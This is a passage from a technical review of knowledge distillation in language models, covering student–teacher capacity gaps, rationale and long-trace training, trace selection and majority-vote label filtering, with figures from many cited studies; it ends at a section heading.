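Sarkar and Deka measured the features of Pythia-410M, a model with a width of 1,024, by training a second network to separate its internal activity into distinct patterns. In a middle layer they found 28,665 features, each active about 0.8% of the time. At that level of activity, a model can hold about 27 features per unit of width. A student would need a width of 1,065 to hold them all, while one with a width of 128 has room for 3,446 and loses the other 25,219. Their minimum-width theorem assumes that the student keeps the most important features and that its width is the main bottleneck. Under these assumptions, the student's loss cannot fall below the combined importance of the features it drops, however long it trains.

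Sarkar and Deka tested this by distilling the model into five students with different widths but the same number of layers. The mismatch with the teacher was 1.32 nats per token at a width of 128, 0.73 at 512 and 0.59 at 1,024. It fell as width increased, as predicted, but under the theorem it should be close to zero at 1,024. Sarkar and Deka treat 0.59 as a constant unrelated to width and attribute the rest to lost features, so width accounts for 56% of the mismatch in the narrowest student and 20% at a width of 512. A student with the teacher's exact shape could in principle copy it perfectly, so the constant may reflect short training, on about 490 million tokens.

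The lost features seem to be fine details. A simple classifier could detect whether a text was in French, about sport or about medicine nearly as well from the internal activity of even the narrowest student as from the teacher's.

The theorem limits how closely a student can match its teacher, but it does not explain the capacity gap. A student that always kept the most important features would drop more of a richer teacher's features, but there would be no reason for its performance to fall. Sarkar and Deka used only one teacher, so their experiment cannot settle this.

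Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, looked at the training data instead. They had two large teachers solve the same mathematics problems. For each problem, they picked the solutions to which the untrained student gave the highest and lowest probability. They then trained one copy of the student on the likely solutions and another on the unlikely ones.

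After one pass through the data, the likely solutions gave better results in almost every case. After five passes, the outcome depended on the student. A 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 57.6% on MATH with likely solutions and 44.4% with unlikely ones. An 8-billion-parameter student scored 92.0% with likely solutions and 93.0% with unlikely ones, and did better with unlikely solutions on nine of ten tests. After training on unlikely solutions, the smallest student tended to copy the question and then repeat a wrong answer.

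These students differ in more than size. The 7-billion-parameter student is a mathematics specialist and the 8-billion-parameter one belongs to a later generation, so prior knowledge may matter as much as size. Each score is also the best of up to 20 saved versions of the student, which favors training runs whose scores fluctuate widely.

Dang and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about linear classifiers, models that make a decision from a weighted sum of their inputs:

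final student = initial student + P ( teacher − initial student )

Each term is a list of weights, and P keeps only the part of the difference between teacher and student that the training data reveals and the student can represent. Suppose the teacher's three weights differ from the student's by 2, 3 and 1. If the data reveals only the first two differences and the student can change only its first weight, its weights change by 2, 0 and 0. More data about the second weight would not help this student.

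This theorem doesn't explain harm either, because it implies that data beyond the student's reach has no effect. The best clue comes from the reruns by Kajitsuka and colleagues, in which students trained with fewer updates lost less performance. Long training on text unlike what the student would generate may disturb abilities it already has, whatever the size of the teacher.

### How much the remedies gain

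Developers can put an assistant model between the teacher and the student, order the training material, or change the teacher. Yim and colleagues tested assistants on GPT-2 and OPT, two older model families. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) combined an easy-to-hard order with a change of teacher. *TeacherGRPO* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the teacher to the student and compared the result with simpler remedies. The table includes one student model from each study.

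| Student and test | Remedy | Before distillation | Ordinary distillation | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 120 million parameters, overlap with reference answers | One assistant | not given | 24.6 | 27.2 |
| | Two assistants | not given | 24.6 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion, school mathematics (GSM8K) | Smaller teacher, then larger | 41.4 | 44.9 | 46.0 |
| | The same, with problems from easy to hard | 41.4 | 44.9 | 48.5 |
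| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion, date puzzles and science questions | Dropping the hardest 10% of examples | 28.8 | 34.9 | 38.2 |
| | One assistant | 28.8 | 34.9 | 38.1 |
| | Adapted teacher | 28.8 | 34.9 | 42.7 |

In Yim and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, a chain with two assistants scored lower than direct distillation on overlap with reference answers, although they state that multi-step distillation always improves on a single step. Oddly, the 120-million-parameter student scored 27.2 with a 760-million-parameter assistant, while a student almost three times as large scored 26.3 with the same assistant. The test had only 500 prompts, so random variation could easily account for a point or two. The gains for OPT are larger, from 26.7 to between 30.1 and 30.6, and Lei and colleagues found that an assistant added 3 to 4 points with each of three distillation methods. One assistant is therefore worth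 trying, but whether a second helps needs to be tested separately.

Cao and colleagues ran each experiment three times. With ordinary distillation, their small and large teachers produced equally good students, within the error. The combined method divides the problems into an easy half, which the student learns first from the smaller teacher, and a hard half, which it then learns from the larger one. This added another 3.6 points on GSM8K, about as much as ordinary distillation had added. Reversing either the order of the problems or the order of the teachers removed nearly all of the extra gain. The method needs no extra training, and it also helped on three other tests. The student was still far behind its smaller teacher, which scored 88.5%.

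Adapting the teacher to the student can make both less accurate. Lei and colleagues first tried training a 3-billion-parameter teacher to match its student's probabilities on date puzzles. After 40 steps, the student's accuracy had risen from 30.2% to 38.5%. But by step 80 it had fallen to 29.0%, and the teacher's accuracy had fallen from 59.2% to 43.8%, because the teacher had learned the student's mistakes.

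TeacherGRPO avoids this by using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and shifts towards those that earn a higher reward. It works as follows:

1. The teacher writes several solutions to each problem.
2. Each solution earns a reward for being correct and for using tokens that the student also finds likely. At first this second part covers only the tokens on which the two models differ most, and it gradually widens to the rest.
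3. Long steps lose reward if both models found them predictable, so the teacher learns to cut routine filler and keep the difficult steps.
4. Once the teacher has adapted, the student learns from it by any ordinary distillation method.

The adapted teacher kept its accuracy. Across four tests and three distillation methods, the Qwen student gained an average of 4.9 points over the same methods with the original teacher. Lei and colleagues report a gain of 7.4, which does not match their listed scores. On MATH the gains were smaller, between 0.6 and 2.5 points. Part of the benefit may come from the reward for correct answers, which would improve a teacher even if it were not being adapted to a student. The ablations removed the other two rewards only one at a time, so they do not show how large that part is. The method also needs the files of both models, and Lei and colleagues tried it only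 with teachers of up to 3 billion parameters.

### A procedure for choosing

For a student that will learn one task from a teacher's rationales, the evidence supports this order of work:

1. **Measure the student first.** Give the student and the candidate teachers the same prompt, with a few worked examples. If the teachers are ahead by less than about 30 points, distillation may not pay. Kajitsuka and colleagues tried three tasks just below that line, and each had students that failed to improve. On one, which involved counting objects, a 7-billion-parameter student fell from 82% to between 40% and 56%. The threshold is a rough guide, since some tasks above it failed too.
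2. **Count correct answers.** Have each candidate solve the same training problems. If one supplies at least 1.3 times as many correct answers as another, choose it, even for a very small student. Kajitsuka and colleagues derived that ratio from only two tasks.
3. **Run a trial when the candidates are close.** Distill a small sample from each, with the same number of updates and at least three random seeds. This matters most for students below about 1 billion parameters. Include a smaller teacher and one with short rationales.
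4. **Compare each student with its pre-distillation baseline.** If it got worse, try fewer updates before blaming the teacher. If it still gets worse, keep the original model.
5. **Let running costs break a tie.** In the puzzle experiments, the 7-billion-parameter student of the short-reasoning teacher used 235 tokens per answer and that of the long-reasoning teacher 413, with accuracy within a point.
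6. **Add a remedy only if the student still falls short.** Start with two teachers and an easy-to-hard order, which needs no extra training. An assistant means training another model, and adapting the teacher means a round of reinforcement learning, which is easier to justify when several students will share the result.

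## Asking the teacher for explanations as well as answers

A developer can ask the teacher for a label alone, which is cheapest, or for a rationale as well, which gives the student more to learn from each example. On short classification and commonsense questions, rationales usually add a few points of accuracy, and the student doesn't have to write them once deployed. They can add far more on competition mathematics and programming, but the student then has to write long reasoning for every question, which offsets some of the savings from running a smaller model.

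### One question, two training tasks

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to teach T5 models of 220 million to 11 billion. Their method has four steps:

1. A person writes about ten worked examples, each with a question, a rationale and a label.
2. The teacher reads those examples and a new question, then continues the pattern by writing a rationale and a label.
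3. Each question becomes two training examples for the student. The input starts with a tag, and the student learns to write the label after one tag and the rationale after the other.
4. In use, the software adds only the label tag, so the student answers at once.

One of their questions is how much more carpet Jesse needs to cover her 11-foot by 15-foot room if she already has 16 square feet. The table shows the two tasks and, below them, the simpler format in which the student writes everything in a single output.

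| Format | Student's input | Text the student learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks | Label tag, question | (11 × 15) − 16 |
| | Rationale tag, question | Area is length times width, so the room has 11 × 15 square feet. |
| One sequence | Question | Area is length times width, so the room has 11 × 15 square feet. The answer is (11 × 15) − 16. |

The loss for the two-task format has one term per task:

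L = L_label + λ L_rationale

Each term is the average cross-entropy on its own target text, and λ sets the weight of the rationale term. When λ = 0, this is ordinary fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on questions and labels.

Hsieh and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. e-SNLI and ANLI ask whether one sentence follows from another, CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test, and SVAMP contains arithmetic word problems. These are the accuracies of the 220-million-parameter student, in percent:

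| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.4 | 43.6 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| One sequence, rationale first | 88.9 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Two tasks, rationales from a 20-billion teacher | 89.1 | 48.2 | 63.3 | 63.0 |
| Two tasks, rationales from PaLM | 89.5 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |

With rationales, the student needed only 12.5% of the e-SNLI training examples to beat ordinary fine-tuning on the full set. It needed 25% on ANLI, 75% on CommonsenseQA and 80% on SVAMP. The e-SNLI result is less impressive than it looks, because rationales raised accuracy there by only 1.1 points when all the data was used. Once a student has nearly stopped improving, it can take many more examples to achieve even a gain that small without rationales.

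The 770-million-parameter student beat PaLM on ANLI with 80% of the training examples, while ordinary fine-tuning of the same model did not beat PaLM even with all of them. But PaLM had seen only a handful of examples in its prompt, while the student had trained on most of a human-labelled dataset. In a harder test, PaLM supplied the labels as well as the explanations, and the 11-billion-parameter student still beat it on three of the four datasets. The exception was SVAMP, which has only 800 questions. After questions from a similar dataset were added, the student matched PaLM.

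*Beyond Answers* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2024) later reported a less favourable comparison, based on average accuracy over six sets of commonsense and biomedical questions. An 80-million-parameter student scored 50.7 with Hsieh and colleagues' method and 48.2 with fine-tuning on correct labels, but a 780-million-parameter student scored 66.1 with their method and 70.3 with fine-tuning. The teachers in this experiment had only 3 and 7 billion parameters and averaged 64.5 and 59.9, so fine-tuning alone made the larger student better than either of them. On a set of riddles, the distilled student scored 53.9, close to the better teacher's 53.7, while fine-tuning reached 68.8. The distilled student had probably learned the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones.

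Tian and colleagues then kept the correct labels and added rationales that both teachers wrote after seeing the correct answer. The larger student's average rose to 73.9. Leaving out either teacher lowered the average by about 2.5 points. A weak teacher's rationales can therefore still help a student, as long as the labels come from a better source.

### What a student takes from a rationale

These gains may come from the student learning to reason as the teacher does. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) tested this in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (CoT stands for chain of thought) by damaging the rationales. They had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model explain the correct answers to three sets of multiple-choice questions. They then trained three small students, GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, on the rationale and label as one sequence, with the rationale either before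 or after the label. When the label comes first, the student answers before it writes any reasoning, so the software can stop generating text after the label.

GPT-2 scored 63.1% on CommonsenseQA when it trained on labels alone. With additional text it scored as follows:

| Text added to the label | Placed before the label | Placed after the label |
|---|---|---|
| Full rationale | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| The same rationale, words shuffled | 34.6 | 69.6 |
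| 15 key tokens | – | 71.3 |
| The same 15 tokens, shuffled | – | 71.2 |
| 15 words similar to the label | – | 63.8 |

Placing the rationale after the label instead of before it improved accuracy for all three students on all three datasets, by between half a point and nine points. Shuffling the words of a rationale placed after the label made little difference. Shuffling them in a rationale placed before the label halved GPT-2's accuracy and reduced Phi-1.5's to 19.4%, about chance on a five-choice test. A student trained that way has to write scrambled text in use and then continue from it to an answer.

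Wadhwa and colleagues found the key tokens by measuring how strongly each token of a rationale influenced the model's prediction of the label, and kept the top 15 out of an average of 36. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder would pitch a baseball faster, these included "strength", "throw" and "faster", which link the question to the answer. Learning to predict such words seems to add information about each example, much as a soft label does. Words that merely resembled the label added almost nothing. Meaningless filler tokens in front of the label helped a little, so extra computation may account for part of the gain, but they never did as well as real rationales.

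On these questions, then, students improve without learning to reason step by step. The result may not extend to problems that take many steps, because commonsense questions require little working out. The comparison may also have understated the benefit of reasoning. The teacher already had the answers, and in the baseball example its rationale opens by naming the correct choice. A student that imitates such text gives its answer first and the justification afterwards, even when the rationale comes before the label.

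### Making the answer depend on the rationale

People sometimes read a rationale to check an answer, but the check is worthless if the student's answer doesn't depend on the rationale. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this in *SCOTT*. The problem comes partly from the teacher, since of the 100 GPT-3 rationales the researchers read, 42% gave no information beyond the question and 37% did not justify the answer.

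Their first remedy, contrastive decoding, changes how the teacher picks each token t. The teacher computes its probabilities twice, once after seeing the correct answer and once after seeing a wrong one:

score(t) = log P(t | correct) + log [ P(t | correct) / P(t | wrong) ]

The second term favours tokens that the correct answer makes more likely. Take the question of whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. Suppose the teacher gives "back" a probability of 0.30 after either the correct or the wrong answer, but gives "spine" 0.15 after the correct answer and 0.03 after the wrong one. "Back" scores log 0.30 + log 1, or −1.20, while "spine" has the higher score of log 0.15 + log 5, or −0.29. The actual teacher generated the explanation that the back is not a fruit with ordinary decoding, and that the spine supports the body with contrastive decoding.

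The other remedy changes the student's training. The teacher also writes a rationale for a wrong answer, and the student learns to give that answer when given that rationale. Since the same question now appears with two different answers, the student has to use the rationale to choose between them. A tag marks the wrong-answer examples so that the student does not learn those answers as fact.

Wang and colleagues used a 20-billion-parameter teacher and 3-billion-parameter students. Human judges found that 63% of the contrastive rationales supported the answer, up from 48%, although the judges often disagreed with one another. The researchers then tested the students by randomly replacing half the tokens in each rationale. A student trained on human-written rationales lost only 1.1 points on CommonsenseQA, so its answers depended little on them. Students trained with both remedies lost more,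 but also gained more when given better rationales. They were about as accurate as ordinary distilled students.

SCOTT improves the student's explanations rather than its answers. Larger students were more accurate but less faithful to their rationales, because they could more often answer from the question alone. Its contrastive decoding requires white-box access to the teacher, while its training on wrong answers needs only text.

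### Long reasoning traces

The rationales in these experiments are a sentence or two long. Since 2025, most research on rationales has been about traces thousands of tokens long, in which a model tries an approach, checks it and often starts again. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed how well smaller models can learn from such traces. The teacher, R1, had learned to write them largely through reinforcement learning.

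DeepSeek collected 804,745 training examples, about three-quarters of them reasoning problems and the rest tasks such as writing and translation. The examples totaled about 4.3 billion tokens and averaged 5,355 each, with higher averages for mathematics (6,094) and programming (7,436). For the reasoning problems, DeepSeek kept only traces with correct answers and dropped those that mixed languages or were hard to read. It then trained six Qwen and Llama models on these examples for two or three passes, without reinforcement learning. This is close to Kim and Rush's sequence-level distillation, except that the models learn from long traces instead of translations.

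The table gives the scores of the four Qwen students. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong American school pupils, MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
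| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| The same 32-billion base model, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Teacher, R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o in mathematics but was well behind it in science and programming. The student started from a model specialised in mathematics, which may explain part of the difference.

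DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning, without distillation. After more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each, or over five million attempts in all, it scored 25.6 points lower on AIME than the distilled version. This comparison leaves out the cost of the teacher. DeepSeek estimated that creating the training examples cost about $10,000 in computing time, while training R1 and its predecessor by reinforcement learning cost $284,000, not counting the large base model. As in pretraining, the saving depends on not having to train the teacher. DeepSeek also expected that reinforcement learning after distillation would improve the students further.

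A student may need far fewer examples if it has already learned the subject. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's responses to only 920 past AIME problems beat the best models trained from the same base with reinforcement learning alone. Training on 920 problems can hardly teach a model much mathematics. It more likely taught the student to use what it had already learned, by checking its work and trying another approach when one failed.

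### The length of a trace

DeepSeek's later account in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges that R1 still reasons too long about simple questions. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that R1's students can pick up the same habit, which is a drawback of long traces beyond the cost of collecting them.

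Long answers from a distilled model also tend to be wrong. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted the 7-billion-parameter R1 student's answers to MATH-500 into ten groups by length. Accuracy peaked at 91.1% in the third-shortest group and fell to 24.4% in the longest. Harder problems produce longer answers, so length need not be the cause. These figures are also hard to reconcile with the 7.2% error rate DeepSeek found on the whole test, because the longest tenth of answers alone would contribute 7.6 percentage points of error. The two evaluations must have differed, perhaps in a limit on output length, which would itself make long answers fail.

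Long traces may be unsuitable for training very small students, although Kajitsuka and colleagues' reruns weakened the case for this. Longer traces can sometimes help a small student. *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge whether one event caused another, and the model invented fewer causes as its training traces grew longer. The longest traces explained the events more fully, whereas much of the extra length in mathematics traces may consist of checks and restarts, which would help a small student less.

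Cutting traces short is a risky way to save tokens. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) tested this on a student that learned to operate websites. The student completed 41.5% of its test tasks after training on the teacher's full reasoning, which averaged about 1,000 characters a block, and 33.6% after training with no reasoning. It completed only 31.0% when each block was cut to 500 characters, and 26.8% at 250 characters. The student had probably learned to stop mid-thought and act. This fits Wadhwa and colleagues' finding that damage to a rationale does most harm when the answer follows it. If memory limits force a cut, *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) found it slightly better to keep the start of the trace.

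Other methods shorten traces more gently. In *Compress-Distill* (2026), a separate model rewrites each correct trace in fewer words before the student sees it. The developer does this only once, and the student gives shorter answers from then on. *MI-Distillation* (2026) instead changes the teacher, by interpolating between a model that answers briefly and one that reasons at length. Different blends write traces in different styles, and the method picks the traces that are both informative and learnable. According to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), students of these teachers typically do best with a blend somewhere in the middle.

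The student's performance also depends on whether the teacher sees the correct answer before writing its explanation. In *Recursive Offline Distillation*, students improved when the teacher first tried each problem unaided and received the answer only for those it got wrong, but they got worse when the teacher had the answer every time. Tian and colleagues had found that giving the teacher every answer helped, but their students learned the rationale as a separate task and did not need it to answer. A student that must reason its way to an answer needs examples of that reasoning, and a teacher that already has the answer may leave out the steps needed to find it.

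### Picking traces for a particular student

A teacher can write many correct traces for the same question, and *LARK* (2026) notes that these can give a student very different training signals. Most selection methods therefore consult the student. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation*, score each rationale by how much easier it makes the answer for the student to predict:

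difficulty = perplexity of the answer with the rationale / perplexity of the answer without it

A rationale's difficulty is the student's perplexity on the answer with the rationale divided by its perplexity without it, so a rationale that lowers perplexity from 8 to 2 has a difficulty of 0.25. Yan and colleagues first discard enough wrong rationales to reach a chosen level of accuracy. They then remove near-duplicates until six rationales per question remain, and keep the three with the lowest difficulty.

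With a 250-million-parameter student, this raised accuracy on puzzles about swapped objects from 67.1% to 99.6%. The average gain on the other seven tests was only 2.2 points, and the student still solved just 7% of GSM8K. Another weakness is that a rationale that simply states the answer would get an excellent score. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) adds that removing similar rationales may discard the ones that suit the student best. It proposes selecting rationales while the teacher writes them, which avoids generating complete traces that the student cannot use.

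Small mismatches between teacher and student accumulate over a long reasoning trace. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) therefore looks for traces that are correct and that the student could plausibly have produced. The teacher writes candidate traces, and the method uses the student's own probabilities to choose between them.

A student learns little from text it already predicts well, so picking only the most likely traces can limit what it learns. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) addresses this with the rank-surprisal ratio. This divides the average rank of a trace's tokens in the student's list of predictions by their average surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives each token. Lower is better. A token that the student ranks second with a probability of 0.05 has a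 ratio of 2 / 3.00, or 0.67. One that it ranks first with a probability of 0.90 has a ratio of 1 / 0.105, or 9.5, and one that it ranks 40th with a probability of 0.002 has a ratio of 40 / 6.2, or 6.4. The ratio favours traces whose tokens are unexpected but still among the student's top predictions.

The ratio predicted students' scores better than earlier measures across many teacher-student pairs. But the researchers tested it only on existing mathematics traces, and no measure can help when every available trace suits the student badly. The right balance may also depend on the amount of training, as it did for Dang and colleagues.

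### Labels, short rationales or long traces

Training on labels alone makes sense when correct labels are plentiful and a student fine-tuned on them already outperforms its teacher. Rationales may still add a few points, as they did for Tian and colleagues, so they are worth testing on a small sample if those points matter.

Short rationales suit tasks with few labelled examples and questions that a person could answer without working anything out on paper. The student should learn them as a separate task or after the label, which adds no computation when the student runs. If users of a product rely on the explanation, however, the rationale has to come before the answer, and the developer should corrupt some rationales to check that the answers change.

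Long traces suit problems that need many steps, such as competition mathematics, programming or tasks on websites. They work best when a program can check the results and the student is already fairly capable. If the student has fewer than about 3 billion parameters, a developer should compare short and long traces.

The comparison should include the computation each answer requires. Computation per token grows roughly with a model's size, so a 1.5-billion-parameter student that writes 6,000 tokens uses about as much computation as a 70-billion-parameter model that writes 130. If the larger model can answer correctly in a short paragraph, distilling long traces into the smaller one saves memory but little computation.

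## Removing the teacher's mistakes by voting and filtering

A student also learns its teacher's mistakes, so developers often try to remove them before training. One method is to ask the teacher the same question several times and keep the most common answer. This corrects the teacher's occasional mistakes but reinforces those it makes most of the time. Checking answers against a known solution catches both kinds, but it has rarely improved small students in controlled comparisons, and it discards the hardest questions first.

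### The arithmetic of a majority

Suppose a question has two possible labels and the teacher gives the right one with probability p on each attempt, independently of the others. Five votes produce the right label when at least three of them are right:

P(majority is right) = 10 p³(1 − p)² + 5 p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The numbers 10 and 5 are the number of ways that exactly three or exactly four of the five votes can be right. Where the teacher is right 70% of the time, the three terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which add up to a majority that is right 83.7% of the time. The majority is right only 31.7% of the time where the teacher's accuracy is 40%.

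If a training set contains equal numbers of both kinds of question, single answers are right 55% of the time, and voting over five answers raises this to only 57.7%. Accuracy peaks at 58.4% with 11 votes. With 101 votes it falls to about 51%, which is worse than asking once, because the vote is then right on almost every question of the first kind and wrong on almost every question of the second.

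The size of the majority gives some indication of how far to trust it. For the same mix and five votes:

| Vote | Share of questions | Winning label is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 51% | 53% |
| 4 to 1 | 36% | 60% |
| 5 to 0 | 13% | 69% |

If every question were of the first kind, a unanimous label would be right 98.6% of the time. In the mixed set, keeping only unanimous labels discards 87% of the questions, and nearly a third of the remaining labels are wrong.

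Voting works better when there are many possible answers, because the wrong ones split the vote. If a teacher solves an arithmetic problem 40% of the time and its errors are scattered over a dozen different numbers, the correct answer will usually win.

### From better answers to better training data

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this kind of voting in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* to get better answers from an already trained model. They sampled 40 solutions to each question from the 540-billion-parameter PaLM and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, but only from 79.0% to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA. Answers with larger majorities were more often right, and 5 or 10 samples gave most of the benefit.

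The method needs answers that a program can compare. *Semantic Voting* (2025) notes that this limits it to tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, where exact matching works. Two good summaries of the same article would count as different answers because their wording differs.

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, used voting to select training data. For each question, they sampled 32 solutions from PaLM and kept every one that reached the most common answer, without looking at the correct answers. After training on these solutions, PaLM scored 73.5% on GSM8K with a single attempt, almost as high as its earlier score with voting. Training on the same data raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter PaLM from 5.0% to 33.4% and that of a 62-billion-parameter PaLM from 29.7% to 57.4%.

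Much of the improvement in those two students probably came from the large model's rationales. Huang and colleagues did not train them on one solution per question chosen without voting, so the contribution of voting is unknown.

### When the samples share a mistake

The formula above assumes that attempts at one question are independent. They are in the sense that the software samples each one separately, but they all come from the same model and prompt. If the model misinterprets a question once, it will probably do so again, so its errors concentrate on particular questions instead of spreading evenly.

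*On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (2026) measures this on 64 mathematics problems with eight attempts at each. Fewer than 10% of the attempts disagreed with the most common answer to their problem. If each attempt had independently had a 90% chance of being right, the most common answer would have been wrong on fewer than 1% of problems. But it was wrong on 13.3% of the problems where at least half the attempts agreed.

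Voting is least reliable on the problems a student can learn most from. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Simplify, Agree, Distill*, had Qwen3-4B attempt 29,434 mathematics problems eight times each. On 9,218 of them, at most six attempts agreed. In 28% of these, fewer than half the attempts agreed on any answer, and in the rest the most common answer was wrong 31% of the time. In one case, six of the eight attempts contained the same mistake.

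Both studies concern self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information. Chen and colleagues took their votes on easier questions instead:

1. For each uncertain problem, the model writes three easier, related ones.
2. It attempts each of these eight times, and the method keeps up to two on which at least six attempts agree.
3. The teacher copy reads their worked solutions while it scores the student's attempts at the original problem.

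Before any selection, average agreement was 77% on the easier problems and 54% on the originals. Without its long reasoning mode, Qwen3-4B improved from 41.0% to 54.2% across five mathematics tests, compared with 46.3% when the teacher copy was given correct solutions to the original problems. The comparison is not quite fair because the second method limited the student to 1,024 tokens per attempt, a quarter of what Chen and colleagues allowed, which cut off many attempts before they reached an answer. When both methods used the same settings on Gemma 4, they performed equally well.

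Repeating the whole cycle of voting and training does not remove shared mistakes either. A model already trained on its own majority answers has little left to learn from another vote. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), a second round added 0.9 points on one competition test but took twice the compute, and a third round lost the gain.

### Voted labels and smaller students

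*Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared single labels from a GPT-3.5 teacher with votes over five labels on six text classification tasks. Voting changed the accuracy of the training labels by less than 0.4 points on every task.

The samples were too similar for voting to help much. On TREC, a task of sorting questions by the type of answer they need, GPT-3.5 mislabelled 29% of the training questions. Yet five samples per question contained only 1.17 different labels on average, so at least 83% of the votes were unanimous. On 22% of the questions, none of the five samples was right, so no voting rule could have chosen the correct label.

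In a second experiment, reported in *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) had R1 classify each of 2,000 US Supreme Court opinions five times as conservative, liberal or neither. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on the 8,300 traces whose answer matched the majority of R1's five answers for that opinion. The student's accuracy rose from 27.1% to 81.9%, above R1's own 73.9%. When they instead kept the 7,360 traces that agreed with legal experts, the student reached 82.8%, a difference too small to separate the two methods on a test of about 1,500 opinions.

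If the two filters had the same 10,000 traces to choose from, at least 940 (11%) of the traces in the voted set were wrong. The student still outperformed R1. But there was no student trained on unfiltered traces, so the result does not show whether voting helped or whether the student would have outperformed R1 without it.

Five attempts cost five times as much as one, and a single trace from a reasoning model can run to thousands of tokens. When there are only two possible labels, a developer can stop as soon as three votes agree. This always gives the same winner as five votes and takes 3.9 calls on average if the teacher is right 70% of the time, but it shows the size of the majority less precisely.

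### Asking for several labels at once

A single call can obtain more information than repeated sampling if the prompt asks for it. Xia and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for all the labels that might apply, which they call candidate annotations, and left the student to work out which was right. The student was RoBERTa-base, a small classifier. Its training works as follows:

1. At first, the candidates share the target equally. If the teacher named "entity" and "location", each gets 0.5.
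2. The student's own predictions then replace this even split. If the student gives "entity" 0.2, "location" 0.6 and other labels 0.2, the new target is 0.25 for "entity" and 0.75 for "location".
3. If the student's favourite label is not among the candidates, training leaves the example out. Should the student become very confident in that label, the example returns with that label as its target.
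4. For examples that the student already fits well, the method sharpens the target further towards the leading candidate.

The table compares ways of labelling TREC. The first row comes from FreeAL, an earlier method that trains on single labels with similar protection against errors, so it is the control for the other rows.

| Teacher's labels | Calls per question | Labels per question | Right label included | Student's test accuracy |
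|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 1 | 1.00 | 71.1% | 82.3% |
| All labels from 5 samples | 5 | 1.17 | 77.6% | 81.4% |
| All labels from 40 samples | 40 | 1.39 | 84.3% | 82.3% |
| Candidates from one prompt | 1 | 1.70 | 89.1% | 87.8% |

Taking 40 samples from the teacher worked no better than taking one. Prompting the teacher to list candidate labels turned up the right label more often than the 40 samples did and produced a much better student. Sampling produces an alternative label only if the teacher sometimes gives it as its answer, but a teacher that always gives the same answer can still list a second candidate when prompted.

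The candidate method's gain over FreeAL was largest on TREC. On the other five tasks, it was 0.1 to 2.3 points. Human labels were still much better on some tasks. They gave a score of 97.8% on TREC. On Banking, a set of customer requests with 77 possible labels, they gave 93.3%, compared with 76.0% for the candidate method. A stronger teacher, GPT-4o, narrowed the gap with human labels on TREC, where the student scored 96.4%, compared with 93.8% for FreeAL.

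The teacher was poor at choosing between its own candidates. When Xia and colleagues sent the list back to GPT-3.5 and asked for the correct label, it was right on 71.0% of the TREC training questions, about the same as before, while the student was right on 79.7%. The student has the advantage of training on thousands of questions together, so if "location" is a candidate for nearly every question that begins with "where", it can learn that pattern and apply it to the doubtful cases.

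Xia and colleagues also proved a theorem about when this works, for simple classifiers with fixed features. A student trained on the teacher's top two labels can recover every correct label as long as

share mislabelled as c′ + share mislabelled in any way < 1

for every true class c and every wrong label c′. The shares refer to examples of class c. Rearranged, this means that the right label must be commoner than any single wrong one. A student trained on single labels needs the right label to lead by a margin. Both conditions fail if the teacher mislabels most examples of a class in the same way, which is also where voting fails.

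### Finding bad labels with the student

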